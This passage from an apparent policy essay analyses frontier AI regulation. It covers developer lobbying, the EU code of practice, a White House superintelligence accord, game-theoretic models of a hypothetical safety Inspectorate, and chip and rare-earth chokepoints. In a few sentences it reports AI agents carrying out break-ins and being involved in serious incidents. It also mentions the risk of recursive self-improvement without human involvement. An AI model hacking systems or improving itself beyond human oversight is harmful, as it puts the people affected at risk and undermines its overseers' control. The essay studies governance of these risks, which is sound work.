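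OpenAI moved from seeking relief from state laws to supporting some of them, though it wanted a single set of rules throughout. The failure of the moratorium and the summer's break-ins by AI agents probably contributed to the shift.

Other developers may lobby for something different. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Congress that developers lobby will also change in January 2027, when Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

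### Writing the tests

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli explain why companies have so much influence over the international technical standards that private bodies write for products and financial reporting. Governments leave this work to private bodies partly because their own officials lack the expertise, and most people who have it work in the industry.

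But Büthe and Mattli found that, besides expertise, a company needs to hear about a proposal early, before the drafters have made the main choices, and needs a national organization that can represent it effectively. Companies that got involved late had to pay to adapt to somebody else's design. European companies did well in product standards because each country had one main standards body that passed information in both directions, while American companies had to work through many competing bodies. In financial reporting, where the United States had a single main standard-setter, the Americans had the advantage.

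On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. Much can depend on how capability is measured, and OpenAI would measure it partly by perplexity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Models read text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Suppose two equally good models each give the word "inspectorate" a probability of 1 in 16. The first reads it as one token and scores 16. The second reads it as two tokens, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and scores 4. A regulator that compared the raw scores would think the second model was far more capable.

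Measuring per character would solve this problem, but someone would still have to choose the unit, the test text and the threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, which suggests that it does not obviously favour OpenAI over its closest rival.

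Büthe and Mattli's point about early information also applies to American policy. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller laboratories complained. Laboratories that haven't seen a draft can't help improve it, even if they have excellent engineers.

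### Signing part of a code

The EU's code of practice has two chapters for all developers of general-purpose models, on transparency and copyright, and a third, on safety and security, for developers of the most advanced models. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). A company that mainly wanted to avoid safety checks would probably refuse the safety chapter first. If xAI had been forced to accept or reject the whole code, it might have rejected it.

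Meta did not sign any part of the EU's AI code of practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other means, so Meta's refusal did not change its legal duties.

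Developers that signed the EU code of practice expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A developer can refuse to sign more confidently if it expects its home government to object to any penalty.

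### Offering a voluntary substitute

On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
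2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

The accord is not legally enforceable. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company chooses its own auditor, lenient auditors may win more business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them.

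Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU code. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing, although both companies had signed the EU code. Whether a company signs one document is therefore weak evidence of its view of regulation in general.

It is too early to say whether the accord will replace stricter rules or lead to them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows those standards to become law. The meetings could give the six companies the early influence that Büthe and Mattli describe. If the companies' governments later cited the accord as a reason to reject outside inspectors, it would be replacing stricter rules.

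Voluntary measures can still help a later regulator. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Officials who have tested models this way would be better prepared to do so under a binding law. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and is most likely to want to when the results are bad.

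### Withholding a product

A developer's threat to withhold a product is believable only if complying would cost it more than leaving the market. Suppose the Inspectorate's members refuse to admit any model it has not approved, and inspections would cost each developer $2 billion a year in delays and staff. A developer that earns $5 billion a year in those countries would be bluffing if it threatened to leave. A second developer that gives its models away and earns only $300 million a year there would be $1.7 billion a year better off if it left.

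OpenAI's retreat in 2023 fits the first case. In May, Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls.

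In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. It released these models free of charge, so it had less revenue to lose than a company that sells access. The dispute was mainly about the use of Europeans' personal data, so it may not show how developers would respond to safety rules.

### Moving staff, training or headquarters

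Relocation is the most expensive response for a developer, but it is one of the easiest to raise when lobbying. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it regulated large models without considering how risky their uses were, so the veto does not prove that the warning worked.

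The bill would have covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, so moving would not have helped much. Lehane argued similarly in 2025 that a liability regime might push start-ups out. Start-ups can move more easily than OpenAI, but they would still have to give up their Californian customers to escape the law.

An AI developer could register in a country outside the Inspectorate and still need approval to sell to the Inspectorate's members. In shipping, for example, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register over 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for foreign owners who want lower taxes or lighter rules. But since 1982 European countries have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, and they can detain unsafe ones regardless of where they are registered.

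A developer's home state may also object to a move. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its technology export rules. An American developer that trained its models abroad would face American export controls and still depend on chips and cloud services that governments can restrict.

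### Do rules fall or spread?

One well-known prediction is that this pressure lowers standards, because governments relax their rules to compete for companies. Another is that the rules of a large, strict market spread, because companies prefer to meet one standard everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel made the second argument in *Trading Up* (1995), using California's car emissions rules as an example, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford applied it to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020).

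Bradford says that a market's rules spread only when the market is too valuable to give up, its regulator is able and willing to be strict, companies cannot escape the rules by moving, and making a different version for each market is impractical. Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, so a rule about training affects every customer. But the developer can easily release the finished model in one country and not another, as Meta did.

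Some evidence suggests that AI rules spread from one jurisdiction to another. Most large American developers signed the EU code, and OpenAI offered it as a model for California. New York and Illinois followed California's law, and Illinois added independent verification, so competition between the three states did not lower standards. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a commentary critical of state regulation, warns that California's rules could in effect set national policy.

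Other evidence suggests that rules are becoming weaker. SB 53 is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, and the White House accord has no penalties. To show that competition caused this weakening, we would need records of officials relaxing a rule because they feared losing developers.

A widely adopted rule can also hinder stricter ones. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane cited the EU code as a reason for California not to add duties of its own. A country with no AI rules would gain from copying the code, but developers could cite it against a state that wanted to go further. They might also treat a global body's standards as a maximum instead of a minimum.

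### Two proposals from developers

OpenAI backed a global safety body in May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. OpenAI's Lehane said the United States could use its technological lead to create a body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that he compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes.

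In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) says the forum would include government representatives and independent experts. Two weeks later Lehane described the planned framework as "grounded in a democratic vision for AI". China seems unlikely to join on those terms. The IAEA is also an awkward comparison for a US-led forum, because the United States has one vote in the agency's General Conference, like every other member.

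Amodei's plan begins inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

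Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, on the third step, Amodei said American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He wants to keep chip export controls and begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons.

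*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a national law under which a government agency or licensed third party would test models and could block their training, internal use or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait.

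OpenAI's proposal of the same day relies on agreement among developers. According to Diario TI, it gives governments no specific role and does not say who would verify compliance. This fits poorly with Lehane's July statement that democratic governments, not only laboratories, should make the critical decisions. Of the two November proposals, Amodei's is therefore closer to what a safety body would need, although it concerns American law and creates no international institution.

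### Why would a company ask for regulation?

A developer might support a global body because it worries about safety, wants uniform rules, or expects the rules to hurt its rivals. Even a completely selfish developer could want to be regulated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

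| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 4 on any developer it catches racing. If the chance of being caught is above one in four, a developer that expects its rival to slow down will slow down too. If the chance is above one in two, slowing down is best even if the rival races. Embedded evaluators and inspectors matter in this example because they raise the chance of detection.

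In June 2026, Anthropic similarly called for a way to verify that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A request for common rules is therefore weak evidence of a company's motive. The details of what the company supports, and what it does before it is required to, are stronger evidence.

| Motive | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it |
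|---|---|---|
| Concern about safety | Accepts losses before rivals do, and supports checks that could stop its own models | Drops its support when a rule would delay a launch |
| Uniform rules | Prefers one standard, even if it is fairly strict | Lets states or countries add stricter rules |
| Advantage over rivals | Supports rules that it already meets and others do not | Supports limits that fall hardest on the market leader |

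Amodei would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, so Anthropic's position on state law conflicts with the wish for uniform rules. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the AI rules. The proposed waiting period would probably hurt a leading company most, because rivals could use the time to catch up.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is some evidence of concern about safety, but how much Anthropic gave up is unclear. The company is using the time partly to protect its model weights, which it would want to do for commercial reasons anyway, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been ready for training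 in November.

There are also reasons to suspect a competitive motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Export controls would hold back Chinese rivals, although they might also serve security. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. He also considers its idea of good safety practice badly inadequate, and a company with inadequate standards could sincerely support rules that are too weak.

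OpenAI's record best fits a wish for uniform rules, which its executives state openly. Altman's forum could also help OpenAI commercially, because participating countries would gain access to technology it sells. But OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". Its own agents had been involved in serious incidents, so it might have had to pause regardless of its views on regulation.

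Nair sees OpenAI's support for state laws as a way to protect established companies. But Nair also reports that OpenAI wants national rules to exempt start-ups and models with openly released weights. Those exemptions would help some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes the accusation less convincing.

A company's motives matter to negotiators mainly because they help predict when it will withdraw its support. A company that wants uniform rules may oppose a global body once members start adding their own requirements. One that wants an advantage over its rivals may lose interest if they learn to pass the tests. The best evidence of a company's motives would be its response to a rule that delayed one of its important products while a competitor's went on sale.

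### Open-weight and Chinese developers

A developer that keeps its weights private can block access from a country, monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model. Publishing the weights removes most of this control, which gives a developer more reason to resist duties that continue after release. It can also avoid a market more easily, as Meta did, although a licence that excludes Europeans will not stop them from obtaining copies. However, a company that publishes weights may still accept regulation. Mistral AI has released the weights of many of its models, and it signed the whole EU code.

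No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories, but Chinese companies have signed other commitments. Zhipu AI was one of the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar ones at home that December. China also requires companies to file many public chatbots with regulators before launch, and the checks cover political content as well as safety. A Chinese developer would therefore find prior approval familiar, but might worry about showing its models to foreign inspectors.

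Chinese companies may also doubt that American developers want rules for everyone's benefit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to restrain China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper does not speak for Chinese developers, but its criticism has some basis because Amodei hopes that a wider American lead will make China more willing to negotiate.

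DeepSeek rejected a foreign regulator's jurisdiction in January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked how it handled personal data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the model's weights and run it on their own computers.

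## How supply chains change the choices

DeepSeek could ignore an Italian regulator partly because it needed nothing from Italy. A government that leaves a safety body, however, may still depend heavily on the remaining members for chips, chipmaking machines, minerals, data centres and finished models. In the payoff example, this dependence is why Country A loses access worth 3 when it leaves the Inspectorate.

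### Two meanings of "diffuse"

People often call the AI supply chain diffuse, but the word can mean two things with opposite effects. In a *dispersed* supply chain, the necessary stages are in different countries, even if each stage has few suppliers. In a *substitutable* supply chain, a buyer cut off by one supplier can buy from another.

Suppose three members of the Inspectorate supply Country A, and each has a 50% chance of cutting off its supplies if Country A leaves. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they decide independently, though real allies would not.

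| Supply chain | What Country A needs | Chance of losing access | Expected loss | Value of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed: one member makes the machines, one the chips and one the memory | All three | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Substitutable: all three sell the same finished chips | Any one | 0.5³ = 12.5% | 0.4 | 4.6 |

Staying is worth 3 and shifting forum is worth 4. Exit is therefore the worst of the three choices in the first case and the best in the second, although both cases have the same number of supplier countries.

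In the original example, Country A lost 3 by leaving, so exit was worth 2. Once other suppliers reduced the loss to 0.5, exit was worth 4.5. Exit and forum shifting are worth the same when the loss is 1, so Country A prefers exit only if it can replace more than two thirds of the access it loses.

### From machines to models

A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can deny access. The AI supply chain has several chokepoints in different countries. The foundry shares in the table come from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and the chip-design shares from The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the estimates for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that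 feed data to an AI processor. The figures for data centres (Pilz and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*) and cloud services (Synergy Research Group) date from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Stage | Supplier shares | States with most control | Can a buyer switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML makes all the most advanced ones | Netherlands, United States | No |
| Chip design | In China: Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | United States, China | Partly in China, less elsewhere |
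| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, United States | Rarely, for the best chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States | Among three companies |
| Rare-earth refining | China over 90% | China | Slowly |
| Data centres | United States about 75% of AI supercomputing power, China 15% | United States, China | Yes, by renting abroad |
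| Cloud services | Amazon about 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | United States | Between companies more than between countries |
| Model weights | No useful measure, since copies are free | The developer's home state, until release | Yes, if someone publishes them |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on silicon, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese engineers are closer to replacing the older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion machines in July 2026, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. No chipmaker has confirmed using one in production, and adding a completely new model to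 a production line takes at least two years. The bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years but not to have EUV machines in the next decade, according to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026).

A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed a prototype EUV light source in October. It claimed an output of 15 watts but did not switch the device on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018.

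Nvidia is by far the world's largest designer of AI chips, although Google and Amazon design their own. Huawei is the obvious alternative for a country that American suppliers have cut off, but its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it could not meet demand even in China and had no plans to expand abroad for now, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. A government that left a US-backed safety body therefore could not count on replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

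The foundry figures cover contract production of all kinds of chips, so they understate how much the leading AI chips depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC. China's three largest foundries together had 8.5 per cent of the market in the second quarter, down from a peak of about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). These are shares of revenue, and the AI boom has raised the prices of the chips TSMC makes, so Chinese foundries could be making many more chips than in 2022 and still have a smaller share.

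China has done better in ordinary memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies' share of the world market for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose from 5 per cent to 9 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Analysts expect South Korean companies to keep their lead in high-bandwidth memory.

A customer unhappy with Amazon's cloud services can switch to Microsoft or Google. Switching doesn't help a government that the United States has cut off, because all three companies must obey the same US export laws.

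### Using a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a government can gain power from control over a hub in an economic network. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by connecting where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can observe what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

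Their main examples include SWIFT, the Belgium-based system through which banks exchange payment messages. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A safety body could use a register of AI chip owners to help inspectors find undeclared training runs, and a ban on chip sales to punish a state that refused inspection. The body might value the register more, since it can't inspect a data centre it doesn't know about. But the two can conflict, because a government that fears a ban has a reason to hide its chips from the register.

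Carrying out the threat also weakens it. Suppose Country B can spend 1 unit on developing its own chips, which would cut its loss from 3 units to 0.5 if foreign suppliers refused to sell. Development saves 2.5 units if they refuse, so it is worthwhile if Country B puts the chance of a refusal above 40 per cent. Each time suppliers cut somebody off, other buyers have reason to raise their estimates of that chance. A cut-off also gives domestic chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products, and the revenue helps those chipmakers improve.

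### Has China built around the chip controls?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by The Standard. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. IDC's percentages imply that total shipments rose by about 5 per cent, so other suppliers more than made up for the fall in Nvidia's shipments in number of chips.

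They did not necessarily replace the computing power. Huawei's newest chips are still less powerful than Nvidia's, and much of the growth was in chips that may be better suited to running models than to training them. But Huawei can partly compensate by linking very large numbers of chips, and DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for over a year.

Washington later relaxed its restrictions, but this had little effect. Under the conditions it set in January 2026 for licensed exports to China, a product's total shipments there could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, a laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia began shipping its H200 chip, but ServerNews reports that these sales made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Beijing had already started steering companies towards domestic chips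 and required them to seek approval for imports. Xu argued for Huawei's chips on the grounds that their supply was guaranteed, though they were less powerful.

This fits the idea that using a chokepoint gives rivals a reason to build around it. However, China set targets for self-sufficiency in chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, well before the export controls, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort. Chip companies that lose sales under the controls, such as Nvidia and ASML, also have an interest in exaggerating the effect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that the controls had handed a $50 billion market to Huawei. ASML's finance chief said that the proposed MATCH Act would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

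Chinese developers' efforts to get American chips are good evidence that the controls still restrict them, since they would have little reason to make those efforts if Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough. Many rent computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. His claim is unconfirmed.

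On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to limit the renting of US AI chips in data centres abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which quotes the rule, exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The same limit applies to companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's full effect will not be visible before February 2027.

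### China's own chokepoint

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced controls on more rare earths and on some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. American rules similarly cover foreign-made goods that rely on American technology.

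China's October controls worked quickly as a bargaining tool. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for the same period. That rule had extended American trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the American suspension to the trade talks and China's concession.

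China has since extended its suspensions, but only by two months.

| Chinese control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the US military | In force |

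Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licences cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets. China has extended its suspension of the October controls until January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, calls the latest extension a suspension of measures aimed at the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit brought no breakthrough on chips or rare earths.

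China's customers have also started to develop other suppliers. When China cut rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, the Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan's experience suggests that these efforts reduce dependence, but too slowly to help in a sudden crisis.

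Each country's chokepoint also restrains the other country. On 24 November, eight days after the new American chip rule, China announced a second extension of its suspension of the mineral ban, though it could have let the ban return. It may have wanted to protect the trade talks or feared further American controls. A safety body that asked Washington to withhold chips from China as a penalty would have to consider the risk that China would retaliate.

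### Making membership a condition of trade

Governments have sometimes restricted trade to discourage states from staying outside a treaty. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members had to stop trading in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals with states outside the agreement. They also restricted imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep using CFCs, but it lost suppliers and customers. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

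Countries had other reasons besides the trade ban to join the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay those countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests that the money mattered. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, whereas a country that gave up its most capable AI models would have no safe equivalent to buy.

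Countries benefit from lower global emissions whether or not they cut their own, so each has an incentive to leave the cuts to others. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a trade penalty for doing so. Club members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most or all regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

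The higher price was so much harder to sustain because a region's total cost rises faster than the price, while the tariff it avoids by joining stays the same. If the cost of each further cut in emissions rises in a straight line, a price four times as high leads to cuts four times as large at four times the average cost, so the total cost is 16 times as large. This suggests that a small penalty might be enough to keep members in the Inspectorate if they only have to report incidents. It would need a much larger penalty if it could stop their training runs.

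In the payoff example, Country A receives 5 from the others' safety work if it leaves and 3 if it stays, so it leaves unless there is a penalty. Any trade loss greater than 2 makes staying better, and the loss of 3 in the original example is enough. But the penalty doesn't prevent forum shifting, which is still worth 4, more than staying. A trade-linked body may therefore keep all its members and still lose influence as dissatisfied governments make rules elsewhere.

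*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organization that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, by checking whether their regulators met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggested regulating models above a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

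The import ban has an advantage over a chip embargo, because a country that makes its own chips still needs foreign customers. But it would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design it. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

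Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would start with a unique identity for each advanced chip and a common register. Auditors would then track sales and make random checks, and manufacturers would later build security features into the hardware. The agreement would reinforce the international agency's safeguards only after these steps. Belfield argues that AI supply chains are easier to control than nuclear ones. Many stages have only one to three companies, whereas each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists has between six and 59 manufacturers.

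The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have linked access to chips to assurances from other governments. It divided the world into three tiers and gave most countries in the middle tier a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the scheme, which the government said it had never enforced.

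A government cannot easily use chip access to reward safety while also using it for other purposes. If suppliers already deny chips to Country A because they see it as a rival, Country A loses the 3 whether it stays or leaves, so staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth 2. China is in roughly this position, since Washington restricts its access to chips regardless of how it behaves towards a safety body. To give China a reason to join, the members would have to offer to relax those restrictions, which few politicians in Washington would find easy to defend.

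The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle withhold supplies that American companies need if the United States rejected inspections, but the threat would have little credibility because all three depend on American technology and military support. Trade-linked membership would probably be most effective against countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, which need imported chips and cannot easily retaliate, but these are not the countries whose training runs most concern a safety body.

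### When anyone can download the model

Governments can control chips because computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote. Published model weights are much harder to control. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the American rule of January 2025, controlled model weights only for closed models.

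Open weights make exit more attractive, but they replace only part of what a country loses by leaving. Suppose Country A's loss of 3 consists of 1 for models and 2 for chips. If open-weight models replace 0.8 of the loss in models, the total loss falls to 2.2 and exit is worth 2.8, still slightly less than staying. If another country's chips also replace 1.5 of the loss in chips, the total falls to 0.7 and exit is worth 4.3, more than shifting forum. Open weights combined with alternative chips can therefore change the decision even when open weights alone cannot.

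A country that relies on downloaded models still needs chips to run them for many users, and it depends on developers who may stop publishing. Singh reports that, according to a source at a leading Chinese laboratory, developers worry that Washington might restrict or ban Chinese open-weight models. A ban could cut those developers off from American customers, but it could not remove copies already in use elsewhere.

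Chip controls also weaken when training needs less computing power. The November rule lets a Chinese company rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s without needing the new licence. At a realistic rate of use, these chips would perform roughly 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, so they would need just over two years to repeat GPT-4's training run and more than ten years for a run at the Inspectorate's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

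Better algorithms shorten the first figure. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. If that rate continued for the four years after GPT-4's training, the requirement would have halved six times, to a sixty-fourth, and the 750 chips could then train an equally capable model in about 12 days. The estimate is only a rough guide because its data end in 2023.

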